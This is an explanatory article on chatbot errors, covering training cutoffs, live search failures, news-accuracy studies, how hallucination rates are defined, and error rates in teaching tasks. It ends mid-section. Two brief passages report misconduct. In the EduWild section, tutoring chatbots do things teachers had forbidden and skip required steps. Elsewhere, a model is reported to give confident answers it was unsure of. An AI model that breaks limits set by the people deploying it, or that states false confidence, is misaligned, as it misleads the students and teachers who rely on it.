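| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | July 2024 | Mar 2024, June 2024 |

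A chatbot's answer about its own training cutoff is unreliable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave a date almost three years before the one OpenAI gives, probably because much of the text about cutoffs in its training data describes earlier models.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops went through several stages of training, with less text about the later period. They may be right, but at least eleven of their models, from nine developers, have a drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. A change in the questions or in web content would explain this more easily than nine matching training schedules. The later drops are better evidence. For gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the last drop comes more than six months before the stated cutoff.

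The models also differed in how often they declined questions about events after their last drop, although all had the same instruction to admit when they did not know. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of these questions, gpt-oss-120b 32%, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B 13%. An event's date is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to a question about it. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle passages that conflict with their memory, allows for this by first asking each question without the passage to find out what the model already answers correctly.

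Recent events also have thin coverage, because people keep writing about an event for years. The main point spreads quickly, but fewer pages include the details. In Phan and Nguyen's tests, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could name the successor of each of the 29 provinces that had merged into a province with a different name. When asked for the new commune or ward instead, they were right only 40%, 65% and 46% of the time, even though the question mentioned the reform. A chatbot that correctly reports a change may therefore still get the details wrong.

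### An office that changes hands

Suppose that Ana Ruiz has been mayor of a city for four years when Ben Cole succeeds her, two months before a model's cutoff. If web pages name the sitting mayor 1,000 times a month, the training text has 48,000 mentions of Mayor Ruiz and 2,000 of Mayor Cole. A model that simply reproduced these proportions would complete "The mayor is" with Cole's name with a probability of

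2,000 / (48,000 + 2,000) = 4%.

A change of mayor attracts attention, so Cole might get three times the usual coverage. His share would then rise to 6,000 of 54,000 mentions, or 11%. But if the collection contains each older page twice, Ruiz has 96,000 mentions and Cole's share falls to 6%.

Real models do better than this tally because they also learn from dates and from phrases such as "former mayor". Hossain and colleagues (2026), cited by Phan and Nguyen, studied changes of office between 2010 and 2024. In four models with no training beyond pretraining, the earlier office holder scored higher than the later one in only 4.1% to 10.3% of the changes kept for analysis. However, many of those later holders had been in office for years by the cutoff, while Cole has had only two months.

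Putting a date from the last two months in the question makes the model much more likely to name Cole as mayor, because almost every page with such a date names him. Hossain and colleagues found that adding one line with the date put the later office holder ahead in 61% to 81% of the cases where the earlier one had been ahead. A date would not help if Cole had taken office after the cutoff, because the training text would not contain that fact.

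### Why a model cannot tell that its answer is stale

A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so the same question produces the same probabilities two years after release as on release day, unless the prompt includes the current date or newer information. A model that gave Ruiz's name a probability of 95% while she was mayor will still give it 95% after she leaves office. Training can teach the model to warn that mayors change, but its parameters contain no information about whether Ruiz has since left.

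Models have an implicit estimate of the current year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured it in two ways. They asked models directly what year it was. They also gave them openings such as "In 2021 there", with many different years, and looked for the first year at which present and future verbs became more probable than "was" and "were". After post-training, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the post-training data. Without other information, then, a model behaves as if it were still about the time its training ended.

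Stating the year only partly corrects this. The researchers put 351 different years, one at a time, into the standing instructions of a small model they had trained to expect such a line. It named the stated year 94.6% of the time, but changed its verb tenses to match only 1.7% of the time. Among the other models they tested, mostly larger, the best result for tenses was 53.3%.

Phan and Nguyen found a similar pattern with facts rather than verb tense. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of 80 old addresses when the question mentioned the reform. At least 20 of the 67 models passed. When the question did not mention the reform, 14 of those 20 named the new province and no other for at most 11% of the addresses. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised the figure to as much as 100%, depending on the model.

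The location of the date affected the answers. Many chatbots receive the date in the developer's standing instructions. Phan and Nguyen put it there for 12 models that answered without first writing out intermediate steps, and 10 of them still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. When eight models wrote out these steps and the date was in the question itself, seven never gave only the old province.

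These last tests used addresses in the old form, which might have encouraged answers based on the old map. But the addresses left out the province, so the models had to recall it and could not copy it. The researchers added the tests after seeing their first results and ran each one once, so the percentages are rough. The differences are still large enough to support advising users to put the current month in the question, even if the chatbot already has today's date.

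### Live search, step by step

With live search, a model no longer has to rely on what it learned in training, but answering a question then takes several steps, and each can fail differently.

The chatbot first has to decide whether to search. Words like "latest" make the need obvious, but many questions depend on the date without mentioning it. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model answered from older, less strict US standards and expressed no doubt, although the EU had adopted that value as its limit in February 2024. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with access to search may also miss that such a question is time-sensitive. In that case, the model answers from memory.

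If the chatbot does search, the model has to write a query, and its assumptions about the date can affect what it writes. It might add last year's date, or search for "Mayor Ruiz housing policy" after Ruiz has left office, and the search engine will return pages that fit the mistake. A query can also omit something the answer depends on. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A query without a place name could have caused this, though the model could also have dropped the detail later.

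The search engine then ranks the pages it finds, and a page can rank highly without being accurate. In another test, Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. One of Google's Gemini models correctly replied that there were no such reports, but then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

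A model can misread even a good page. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* describes how Microsoft's Bing chatbot, drawing on coverage of court cases, accused a journalist of the crimes he had reported on. The articles may have contained every name and offence, but the chatbot connected them wrongly.

Pages also contradict each other, often because one is older. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages from before and after the Vietnamese reform together, in shuffled order. Seven small models that had not learned about the reform gave the outdated answer 14% to 30% of the time, even though the passages included the current one. Five models that had learned about it did so 0% to 5% of the time. Those five also differed from the others in size or developer, so prior knowledge may not fully explain the gap. Still, the result suggests that search is less reliable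 for the models that need it most. Phan and Nguyen also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which search agents reverted to past dates found on the pages, even though their instructions included the current date.

Lastly, the chatbot adds citations. A link may lead to a real page that does not contain the claim, or that supports only the sentence before it. Readers may still take the link as proof, although it only gives them a place to check the claim.

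### Chatbots and the news

News questions test all of these steps, because the answers change quickly and the chatbot usually has to search. In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 news questions and gave them access to its website. According to The Decoder, 45 journalists assessed the answers and found significant issues in 51%. Tech.co reported in *Study: Half of AI Answers About News Contain 'Significant Issues'* that about a fifth of the answers contained clear factual errors. ChatGPT identified Rishi Sunak as the current Prime Minister five months after he had left office, and Copilot identified Nicola Sturgeon as the current First Minister of Scotland, a post she had left in March 2023. Many BBC pages had the right names, so access to a reliable source was not enough to prevent these errors.

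The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a larger study with the BBC in 2025. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated fact from opinion. Almost half had at least one significant issue, a third had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major accuracy problems, including invented and outdated information. According to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, 22 media organisations in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

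The 45% figure is the share of answers with a significant issue, which could be poor sourcing or missing context, so TechSpot overstates the problem by describing it as the share that contain errors. Closer to 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems. That is about the same as the share with factual errors in the earlier BBC study, so the fall from 51% to 45% in answers with significant issues is weak evidence of progress, particularly since the two studies used different questions and languages.

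Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director general, told DW that the failings are "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual". The study supports this for news, but it does not give an error rate for subjects that change more slowly, such as school history or algebra.

A Full Fact test published in August 2026 compared chatbots' answers before and after a good source appeared. From February, its staff wrote a neutral question about each false claim they were investigating. They put it to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article on the claim, and again afterwards. At least some of the answers relied on live search, since they cited the new articles.

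In the first five months, Full Fact counted 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok and ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. These questions were much harder than most, because Full Fact chose claims that were already misleading people, and there was often no reliable page to find. Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it checked, so the error rate is unknown.

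After Full Fact published its articles, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer, as did every model that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for a victory celebration. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, even though Grok and another Gemini model had used Full Fact's article to correct the same mistake.

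Grok first attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact's article appeared, Grok dropped the quotation but wrote that Mamdani was not the mayor. He took office in January 2026, so the new error seems to come from outdated training data, even though the same reply used a current source for the quotation.

Google objected that Full Fact had used old Gemini models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. The point about the models is fair, but Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's articles were already online, so the result is little evidence of how Gemini would have done before publication. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves, which may well have made the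 fakes harder to spot.

Full Fact tested more ordinary questions, putting the same ones to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed.

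Earlier British tests found the same kind of error. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, a chatbot gave the threshold for declaring donations to parties as £7,500, although it had already risen to £11,180. When the consumer organisation Which? asked about tracing lost pensions, ChatGPT recommended the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists.

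### Which errors search removes, leaves and adds

Measuring what search contributes requires comparing the same model with and without it. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao did this for questions about cancer in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). They used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now old models. Each model answered 62 questions in Japanese three times, once with passages from the website of Japan's Cancer Information Service, once with Google results, and once without either. The service's website covered half of the questions, and the others came from topics people had raised on a public question-and-answer site.

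One of the researchers judged the answers and consulted a physician on the team about unclear cases. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained invented names, or unsupported claims that could cause medical harm. The table shows hallucinated answers as a share of all questions in each group, including those the chatbot declined to answer.

| Source and model | Answered, of 62 | Hallucinations, 31 covered questions | Hallucinations, 31 other questions |
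|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer service, GPT-4 | 22 | 0% | none answered |
| Cancer service, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 6% | none answered |
| Google, GPT-4 | 30 | 6% | 19% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 10% | 35% |

From memory, both models answered everything, and about 40% of their answers contained hallucinations. (The Google rates of 6% and 10% must refer to the covered questions, because 19% of the other 31 is six answers, which alone would make 10% of all 62.)

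Search clearly reduced the number of false answers, but much of the improvement came from chatbots declining to answer. With Google results, GPT-4 answered 16 of the 31 questions that the service did not cover, and about six of those answers contained hallucinations. GPT-3.5 answered 22, and about half of those answers contained hallucinations. When these two chatbots answered such questions, they were roughly as likely to be wrong as the chatbots that answered from memory were overall. The samples are small, but search seems to help most when a good page exists.

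The comparison also favours the cancer service somewhat, because half of the questions came from its own website. GPT-4's caution had a downside too, as it declined to answer 9 of the 31 questions that the service's pages covered, even though it could draw on those pages.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar gap between searching the web and working from selected material. Models had to judge political claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated. Ordinary web search fell short, but supplying curated evidence raised the score from 0.27 to 0.90. The score is a macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible verdict equal weight, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common one. The study relied entirely on PolitiFact, and the supplied evidence came close to containing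 the verdicts, so 0.90 is near the best one could expect, and most users have nobody to select evidence for them.

Live search works well against outdated answers and gaps in a model's memory, provided that the chatbot runs a search and a reliable, current page ranks near the top. It should also reduce invented references, like those found in student work, because a search tool returns pages that exist. It helps much less with reasoning mistakes and overstated claims, which can occur even when the model has the right page.

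Live search also brings in errors that a model working from memory might not make, because the model can repeat whatever the search engine returns. In the cancer study, both chatbots that used Google named the turkey tail when asked which mushroom works best against cancer, though no good evidence supported that answer. GPT-4 gave the same answer from memory, so search had not introduced the claim, but it had not corrected it either.

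Deliberate falsehoods are a greater danger. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news. In its August 2025 audit, they repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell to zero. The Decoder gives rates for individual chatbots from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's. All the rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests only about 30 questions per chatbot, so small differences between chatbots mean little. The Decoder also notes that NewsGuard had found 966 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages a year earlier, many with names that could pass for those of real outlets.

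Wider use of live search may explain both changes. A model that once declined to answer because an event was too recent can now search for an answer, and some of what it finds is false. In the cancer study, search increased refusals, probably because Nishisako and colleagues told their chatbots to answer from the passages supplied and to say so if they did not know. Whether search adds errors probably depends a good deal on whether the developer lets a chatbot decline to answer after a search.

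## What a hallucination rate measures

In the cancer study by Nishisako and colleagues, GPT-4 with Google results gave hallucinated answers to 19% of the questions that the cancer service's website did not cover, or about 38% of the ones the chatbot answered. A reporter could call either figure the chatbot's hallucination rate.

Published rates differ mainly in what they divide the errors by. A reader who doesn't know the divisor can easily misjudge a rate by a factor of two or three.

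### Four rates from one set of questions

Suppose a chatbot gets 100 factual questions. It answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and says it doesn't know the answer to the other 10. A later version answers 80 of the same questions correctly and 18 wrongly, and declines to answer 2.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers over all questions | 30/100 = 30% | 18/100 = 18% |
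| Wrong answers over attempted questions | 30/90 = 33% | 18/98 = 18% |
| Wrong answers over questions not answered correctly | 30/40 = 75% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Unsupported claims per response | needs a count of claims | needs a count of claims |

Dividing the number of wrong answers by all questions asked shows how often a user will get a wrong answer in the long run, though a chatbot can lower this figure by declining to answer more often. Dividing by only the questions the chatbot attempted suits someone who already has an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong.

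Dividing the wrong answers by the questions not answered correctly measures how often the chatbot gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often it fails. In the example, the later version makes 12 fewer errors, yet this rate rises from 75% to 90%. The rate can rise even when the number of errors stays the same. If the earlier version learned the ten answers it had declined to give, it would have 70 right and 30 wrong, and the rate would go from 75% to 100%.

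This table can't show the number of unsupported claims per response, because it records only whether each reply was right or wrong. To find that number, someone has to split the replies into separate claims and check each one. If checkers found 50 unsupported claims in the 100 replies, the rate would be 0.5 per response, whether those claims were spread over half the replies or concentrated in five. Some of them might be in replies whose main answer is correct.

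At a given hallucination rate, longer replies contain more unsupported claims. If 5% of a chatbot's claims are unsupported, a reply with four claims contains 0.2 unsupported claims on average, and a reply with 40 claims contains two. If the errors are independent, 87% of the 40-claim replies contain at least one.

### GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs one of the most quoted hallucination tests. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it as a hard test of factual knowledge. The questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis (2025) reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right. The net score, also called the index, gives 1 point for a right answer,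 −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100. The definition of the hallucination rate, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The rate is therefore a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. By contrast, o4-mini's 75% on SimpleQA was a share of all questions. Under the definition above, it would have been 99%.

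In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, the highest accuracy of any model up to then. The Decoder reported that its hallucination rate was 86%. The two figures look incompatible because they add up to more than 100%, but the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right:

0.86 × 43% = 37%

So GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly and 37% wrongly, and it declined or only partly answered the remaining 6%. Artificial Analysis listed its net score as 20, which matches 57 − 37. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, 39% were wrong.

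The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the model gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. It should have divided 37 by 57, which gives about 0.65, or roughly two false answers for every three correct ones.

That is still a poor result, and GPT-5.5 did worse than its main rivals on the other measures of error too. The Decoder gave hallucination rates of 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and their net scores were 33 and 26. If a is accuracy, h the hallucination rate and s the net score, all written as fractions, then

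s = a − h(1 − a), so a = (s + h)/(1 + h)

By this calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered about 55% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, while Opus 4.7 answered about 46% correctly and 20% incorrectly. GPT-5.5 was only about 2 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its share of wrong answers was 15 percentage points higher.

### The leading models in late 2026

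Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers 3,000 private questions once, in its own words and without tools. The results therefore describe what a model does from memory, without search.

The table combines the company's published figures with shares calculated from them. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

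| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 65–79% | 59% | 12–21% | 14–24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The rate for Fable 5.2 is calculated from its accuracy and its net score of 67. Both are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%, which is too wide a range to show whether it is higher or lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Astra's hallucination rate and ranks its accuracy second to Fable 5.2's, so its accuracy is between those of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The Gemini figures and the rate for Opus 5.5 come from Artificial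 Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

Fable 5.2 was tested in a configuration called "default fallback". When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1, the model's predecessor, this setting sent requests flagged by a safety filter to other Claude models, which wrote about 4% of the output across all the company's tests. A few of the answers credited to Fable 5.2 may therefore come from another model.

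Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is about five times Gemini 4 Carbon's, but per hundred questions it gives 21 more right answers and only about 7 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which gives Fable 5.2 67 points and Gemini 4 Carbon 54. Subtracting 3 points per wrong answer makes sense for someone who wants answers only when the model is at least 75% sure. The two would then be about level, with 43 points for Fable 5.2 and 44 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

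A model with very little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, had the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%. The rate also varies with effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

The choice of divisor means that a model can learn more, make no new errors and still score slightly lower on the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines to answer, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to its overall score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, subtracting 0.14 points, for a net loss of 0.04.

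### Hard questions, easy questions and real ones

None of these percentages is the chance that a chatbot will be wrong about an ordinary question. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that models had largely mastered and added new ones. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, although the models had not changed. Removing easy questions helps a test distinguish between strong models, but the remaining questions are much harder than most of what people ask. A question about how photosynthesis works, for example, is easier because the training text explains the topic thousands of times.

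Suppose that 5% of a person's questions are as hard as those on the test, and that a chatbot gets 12% of these wrong but only 0.5% of the others. Its overall error rate is

0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 1.1%

The hard test overstates this person's error rate by a factor of eleven. An easy test would understate it, because it would measure only the 0.5% error rate on easy questions. With 100 easy questions, the chatbot would have a 61% chance of a perfect score. Yet more than half of this person's wrong answers would come from the hard 5% of their questions, which are often the ones whose answers they are least able to check.

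The lack of search also makes the test less like everyday use. A chatbot that can look things up needs less in memory. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may be particularly suitable for work with external tools, because they can hand those tools the questions they can't answer. This is plausible, but a test without tools measures whether a model declines to answer, and a model that declines readily might still fail to search when it should.

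A random sample of real conversations would contain hard and easy questions in the proportions in which people ask them, which would solve the problem of difficulty. It would also include what tests of short factual questions leave out, such as vague requests, false premises, attached documents, follow-up questions and replies several pages long. The BBC's journalists judged full answers from chatbots that could search, but the BBC chose the questions instead of sampling them at random from real conversations.

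Sampling real conversations is difficult too. They have no answer key, so checkers have to research each claim and will sometimes disagree. Errors in everyday use may also be rare enough that measuring their rate takes a large sample. If 2% of replies contain a serious error, a sample of 1,000 replies will include about 20 of them, but chance could easily make it 11 or 29. The result applies only to the kinds of users sampled, so a rate for programmers would be a poor guide to the rate for schoolchildren.

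Reading replies closely can also reveal faults that none of the four rates captures. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. If such an answer happens to be right, AA-Omniscience counts it as a success, though the user had less reason to rely on it than its tone suggested.

### Changes between model generations

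Comparisons over time are fair only if the test, settings and divisor stay the same. Even a single model's reported rate can change. The Decoder gave Claude Fable 5's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience as 55% when the model came out, but by September 2026 Artificial Analysis put it at 63.6%. A difference of a few points between one model and the next is therefore weak evidence that either hallucinates less.

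OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are fairly comparable because both were tested on the first version of the test, although at slightly different effort settings. In 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered 49% of all questions wrongly. GPT-5.5 answered only 37% wrongly, even though its hallucination rate was 5 points higher, much as in the invented example.

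For Anthropic's models, right and wrong answers sometimes increased together. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, so the net score did not change. In Anthropic's own tests on factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The Decoder likewise attributed Opus 5's 50% hallucination rate to the model answering more often when uncertain.

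The pattern was similar at Google. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, accuracy rose by 10 points, and wrong answers rose from about 2% to 5% of all questions. It is unclear whether wrong answers also became more common with OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its hallucination rate was 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra, but if accuracy had risen from 65% to 70%, for instance, the share of all questions answered wrongly would have stayed about the same.

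Two larger improvements appear when models tested on the first version are compared with their successors on the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, and Gemini 4 Argon about 2%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's overall improvement to fewer hallucinations. Argon was no more accurate than its predecessor, so it seems to have improved mainly by declining to guess. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, wrong answers fell from about 24% to 12% while accuracy rose from 67% to 79%, which suggests that the improvement came from greater knowledge. The second version's new questions make the exact size of both improvements uncertain, but they lowered most models' scores, so they are unlikely to explain improvements this large.

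## How often chatbots are wrong in educational tasks

Students use chatbots to answer quiz questions, explain their marks, guide them through assignments and find references. Researchers have measured chatbot errors in each of these tasks, which are quite different from the obscure factual questions on AA-Omniscience. The published error rates run from about 5% to 98%, partly because some researchers count errors per answer option and others per conversation.

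### Multiple-choice questions from a course

Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, gave four models 70 questions from a university course on interactive visual data analysis, which covers charts that people can explore on a screen. They chose the subject because they expected the models' training text to contain little about it. One researcher wrote the questions from the lecture slides and another reviewed them. Each question had four options and the number of correct ones varied, so a model had to mark every option as true or false.

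The researchers tried twelve prompts on each model, half of them with slides on the topic and half without. The table shows the average for each half.

| Model | Options marked wrongly, no slides | Options marked wrongly, with slides | Questions with any mistake, no slides | Questions with any mistake, with slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 35% | 71% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 21% | 29% | 59% | 65% |
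| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 5% | 42% | 15% |

Without slides, GPT-5.2 marked only 13% of the options wrongly, but each question had four options, and it made at least one mistake on 42% of the questions. With the slides, that share fell to 15%. Both small models did worse with the slides, and Stamatakis and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have made it harder for these models to find the relevant part. The researchers also helped the larger models by picking out the slide set that each question came from, so a student who uploads a whole term's material may gain less.

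Telling a model to act as a student or a professor had no consistent effect. Reordering the answer options changed the small DeepSeek model's share of fully correct answers by up to 9 percentage points, so small differences between prompts mean little. Only three of the seven questions on which the models did worst were also among the hardest for students, so students can't reliably predict where the models will fail from how difficult they find a question themselves.

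The researchers also ran a small experiment to see how GPT-4o's answers affected master's students' scores. Thirty-six students took a short test on visual data analysis twice, and 34 others took one on computer vision twice. In each course, one group had no help, one saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations on the first attempt, and one saw them on the second. GPT-4o had marked 18 of 20 options correctly on the visual data analysis test and 27 of 32 on the computer vision test.

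Among the 11 data-analysis students who saw the answers on their second attempt, the average score rose from 81% to 85%. Seven improved and two did worse. Among the nine computer-vision students who saw them, the average fell from 95% to 94%, and nobody improved. Their first-attempt average was already well above GPT-4o's score of 84%. The main statistical test found no significant effect in either course. It is plausible that a chatbot's answers help students who know less than it does and do little for those who know more, but groups of 9 to 16 students are too small to show whether this is true.

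### Feedback on a statistics exam

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined GPT-4's comments on students' answers to a mock exam. In January 2024, 70 students in an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich took the exam. The researchers used GPT-4-0613, a version that is now old, and gave it each task with the correct solution and the scoring guidelines.

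One researcher, who also marks the real exam, read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a colleague checked the ones flagged as faulty. They found at least one error in 167 pieces, or 7% of the total. They used a broad definition of error that included anything that might mislead a first-semester student. But the colleague checked only the flagged feedback, so errors that the first reader missed would not have been counted.

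Each student received about 34 comments, so an average student got two or three with an error. When the student's answer was wrong, and the student most needed a correct explanation, 11% of the comments contained an error, compared with fewer than 3% when the answer was right.

GPT-4 rarely invented things outright, though it did bring birds and fish into a question about owning dogs or cats. Two misreadings, repeated for many students, accounted for 64 of the 167 faulty comments. In one task, GPT-4 kept using an earlier table after the exam had introduced a new one, and gave the wrong quartiles. In the other, it explained a variable as the number of children in a household, when the variable recorded only whether there were any.

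Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students should notice quickly from wrong explanations that sound convincing. GPT-4 rejected ten correct answers of 0.3021 euros because the sample solution gave 30 cents. Most students would see what had happened, though the mistake is frustrating and could unsettle those already unsure. It is much harder for a beginner to object when GPT-4 describes an ordinal variable, whose values have an order, as unordered. In 14 comments on the chi-squared statistic, which measures association between two variables, GPT-4 showed one valid formula but explained the steps of a different one.

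The researchers worry more about the convincing errors, because a student may misunderstand the concept and never know. The concern is reasonable, but they did not count these errors separately or test which errors students noticed. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as useful, so this error rate evidently did not put many of them off.

### Chatbots that teachers set up

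*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) examines chatbots that higher-education teachers configured by writing instructions in ordinary language. The analysis covers 900 conversations, held from February 2025 to July 2026, between 35 of these chatbots and their intended users, mainly students. Teachers had attached files such as a syllabus or textbook to 32 of the chatbots. When the researchers exported the data, 30 of the 35 ran on Claude models, probably mostly Sonnet 4.6. The earlier conversations must have used older models.

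The researchers defined 29 types of failure in four groups. Factual failures include giving false or incomplete content and breaking limits the teacher had set. Workflow failures disrupt the intended course of the conversation. In a diagnostic failure, the chatbot misreads what the student knows or wants, and in a pedagogical failure, it gives the wrong kind or amount of help. One conversation can contain several failures.

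| Failure | Group | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a step that the teacher required | Workflow | 53.8% |
| Not explaining at the start what the chatbot can do | Workflow | 33.4% |
| Giving too much information at once | Pedagogical | 27.1% |
| Asking several questions at once, most of which go unanswered | Workflow | 21.1% |
| Doing something the teacher had forbidden | Factual | 16.6% |
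| Stating false content or marking an answer wrongly | Factual | 10.1% |
| Giving the full solution before the student has tried | Pedagogical | 8.6% |
| Continuing to ask guiding questions when the student needs an answer | Pedagogical | 5.7% |

Skipped steps were more than five times as common as false content, so a teacher who checks only whether a chatbot's answers are true will miss most of the problems.

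The 10.1% is a share of conversations, so it is not comparable with the 7% of comments in Munich. The 900 conversations contain 10,461 messages, roughly half of them from the chatbots. If each of the 91 conversations with false content had only one wrong reply, fewer than 2% of the replies would be wrong. The share could well be higher, because errors can recur within a conversation and because incomplete answers, self-contradictions and misread course material are coded separately.

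A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged most of the conversations. Two of the researchers first labelled 45 of them by hand, and their agreement on Cohen's kappa was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After they settled their differences, the model's agreement with them was 0.85. That is good, but it pools all 29 failures. At a rate of 10%, only four or five of the 45 conversations would have contained false content, too few to show how well the model detects it. The figures also depend heavily on a few chatbots, since five of the 35 account for 56% of the conversations.

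Liu and colleagues then wrote extra instructions for the chatbots, aimed at the six most common failures. They recruited 200 college students to act as the chatbots' intended users. Half used chatbots with the extra instructions and half used chatbots without them. False content fell from 10.3% of conversations to 2.1%, but skipped steps fell only from 43.9% to 32.2%, and the chatbots gave away full solutions somewhat more often. The same model judged these conversations, and the students were not doing their own coursework, so the improvement may be smaller in a real class.

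### Judging whether a claim is true

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 papers in marketing and management journals was true or false. They asked each question ten times, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the original paper's finding. The researchers used free versions of ChatGPT, according to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*.

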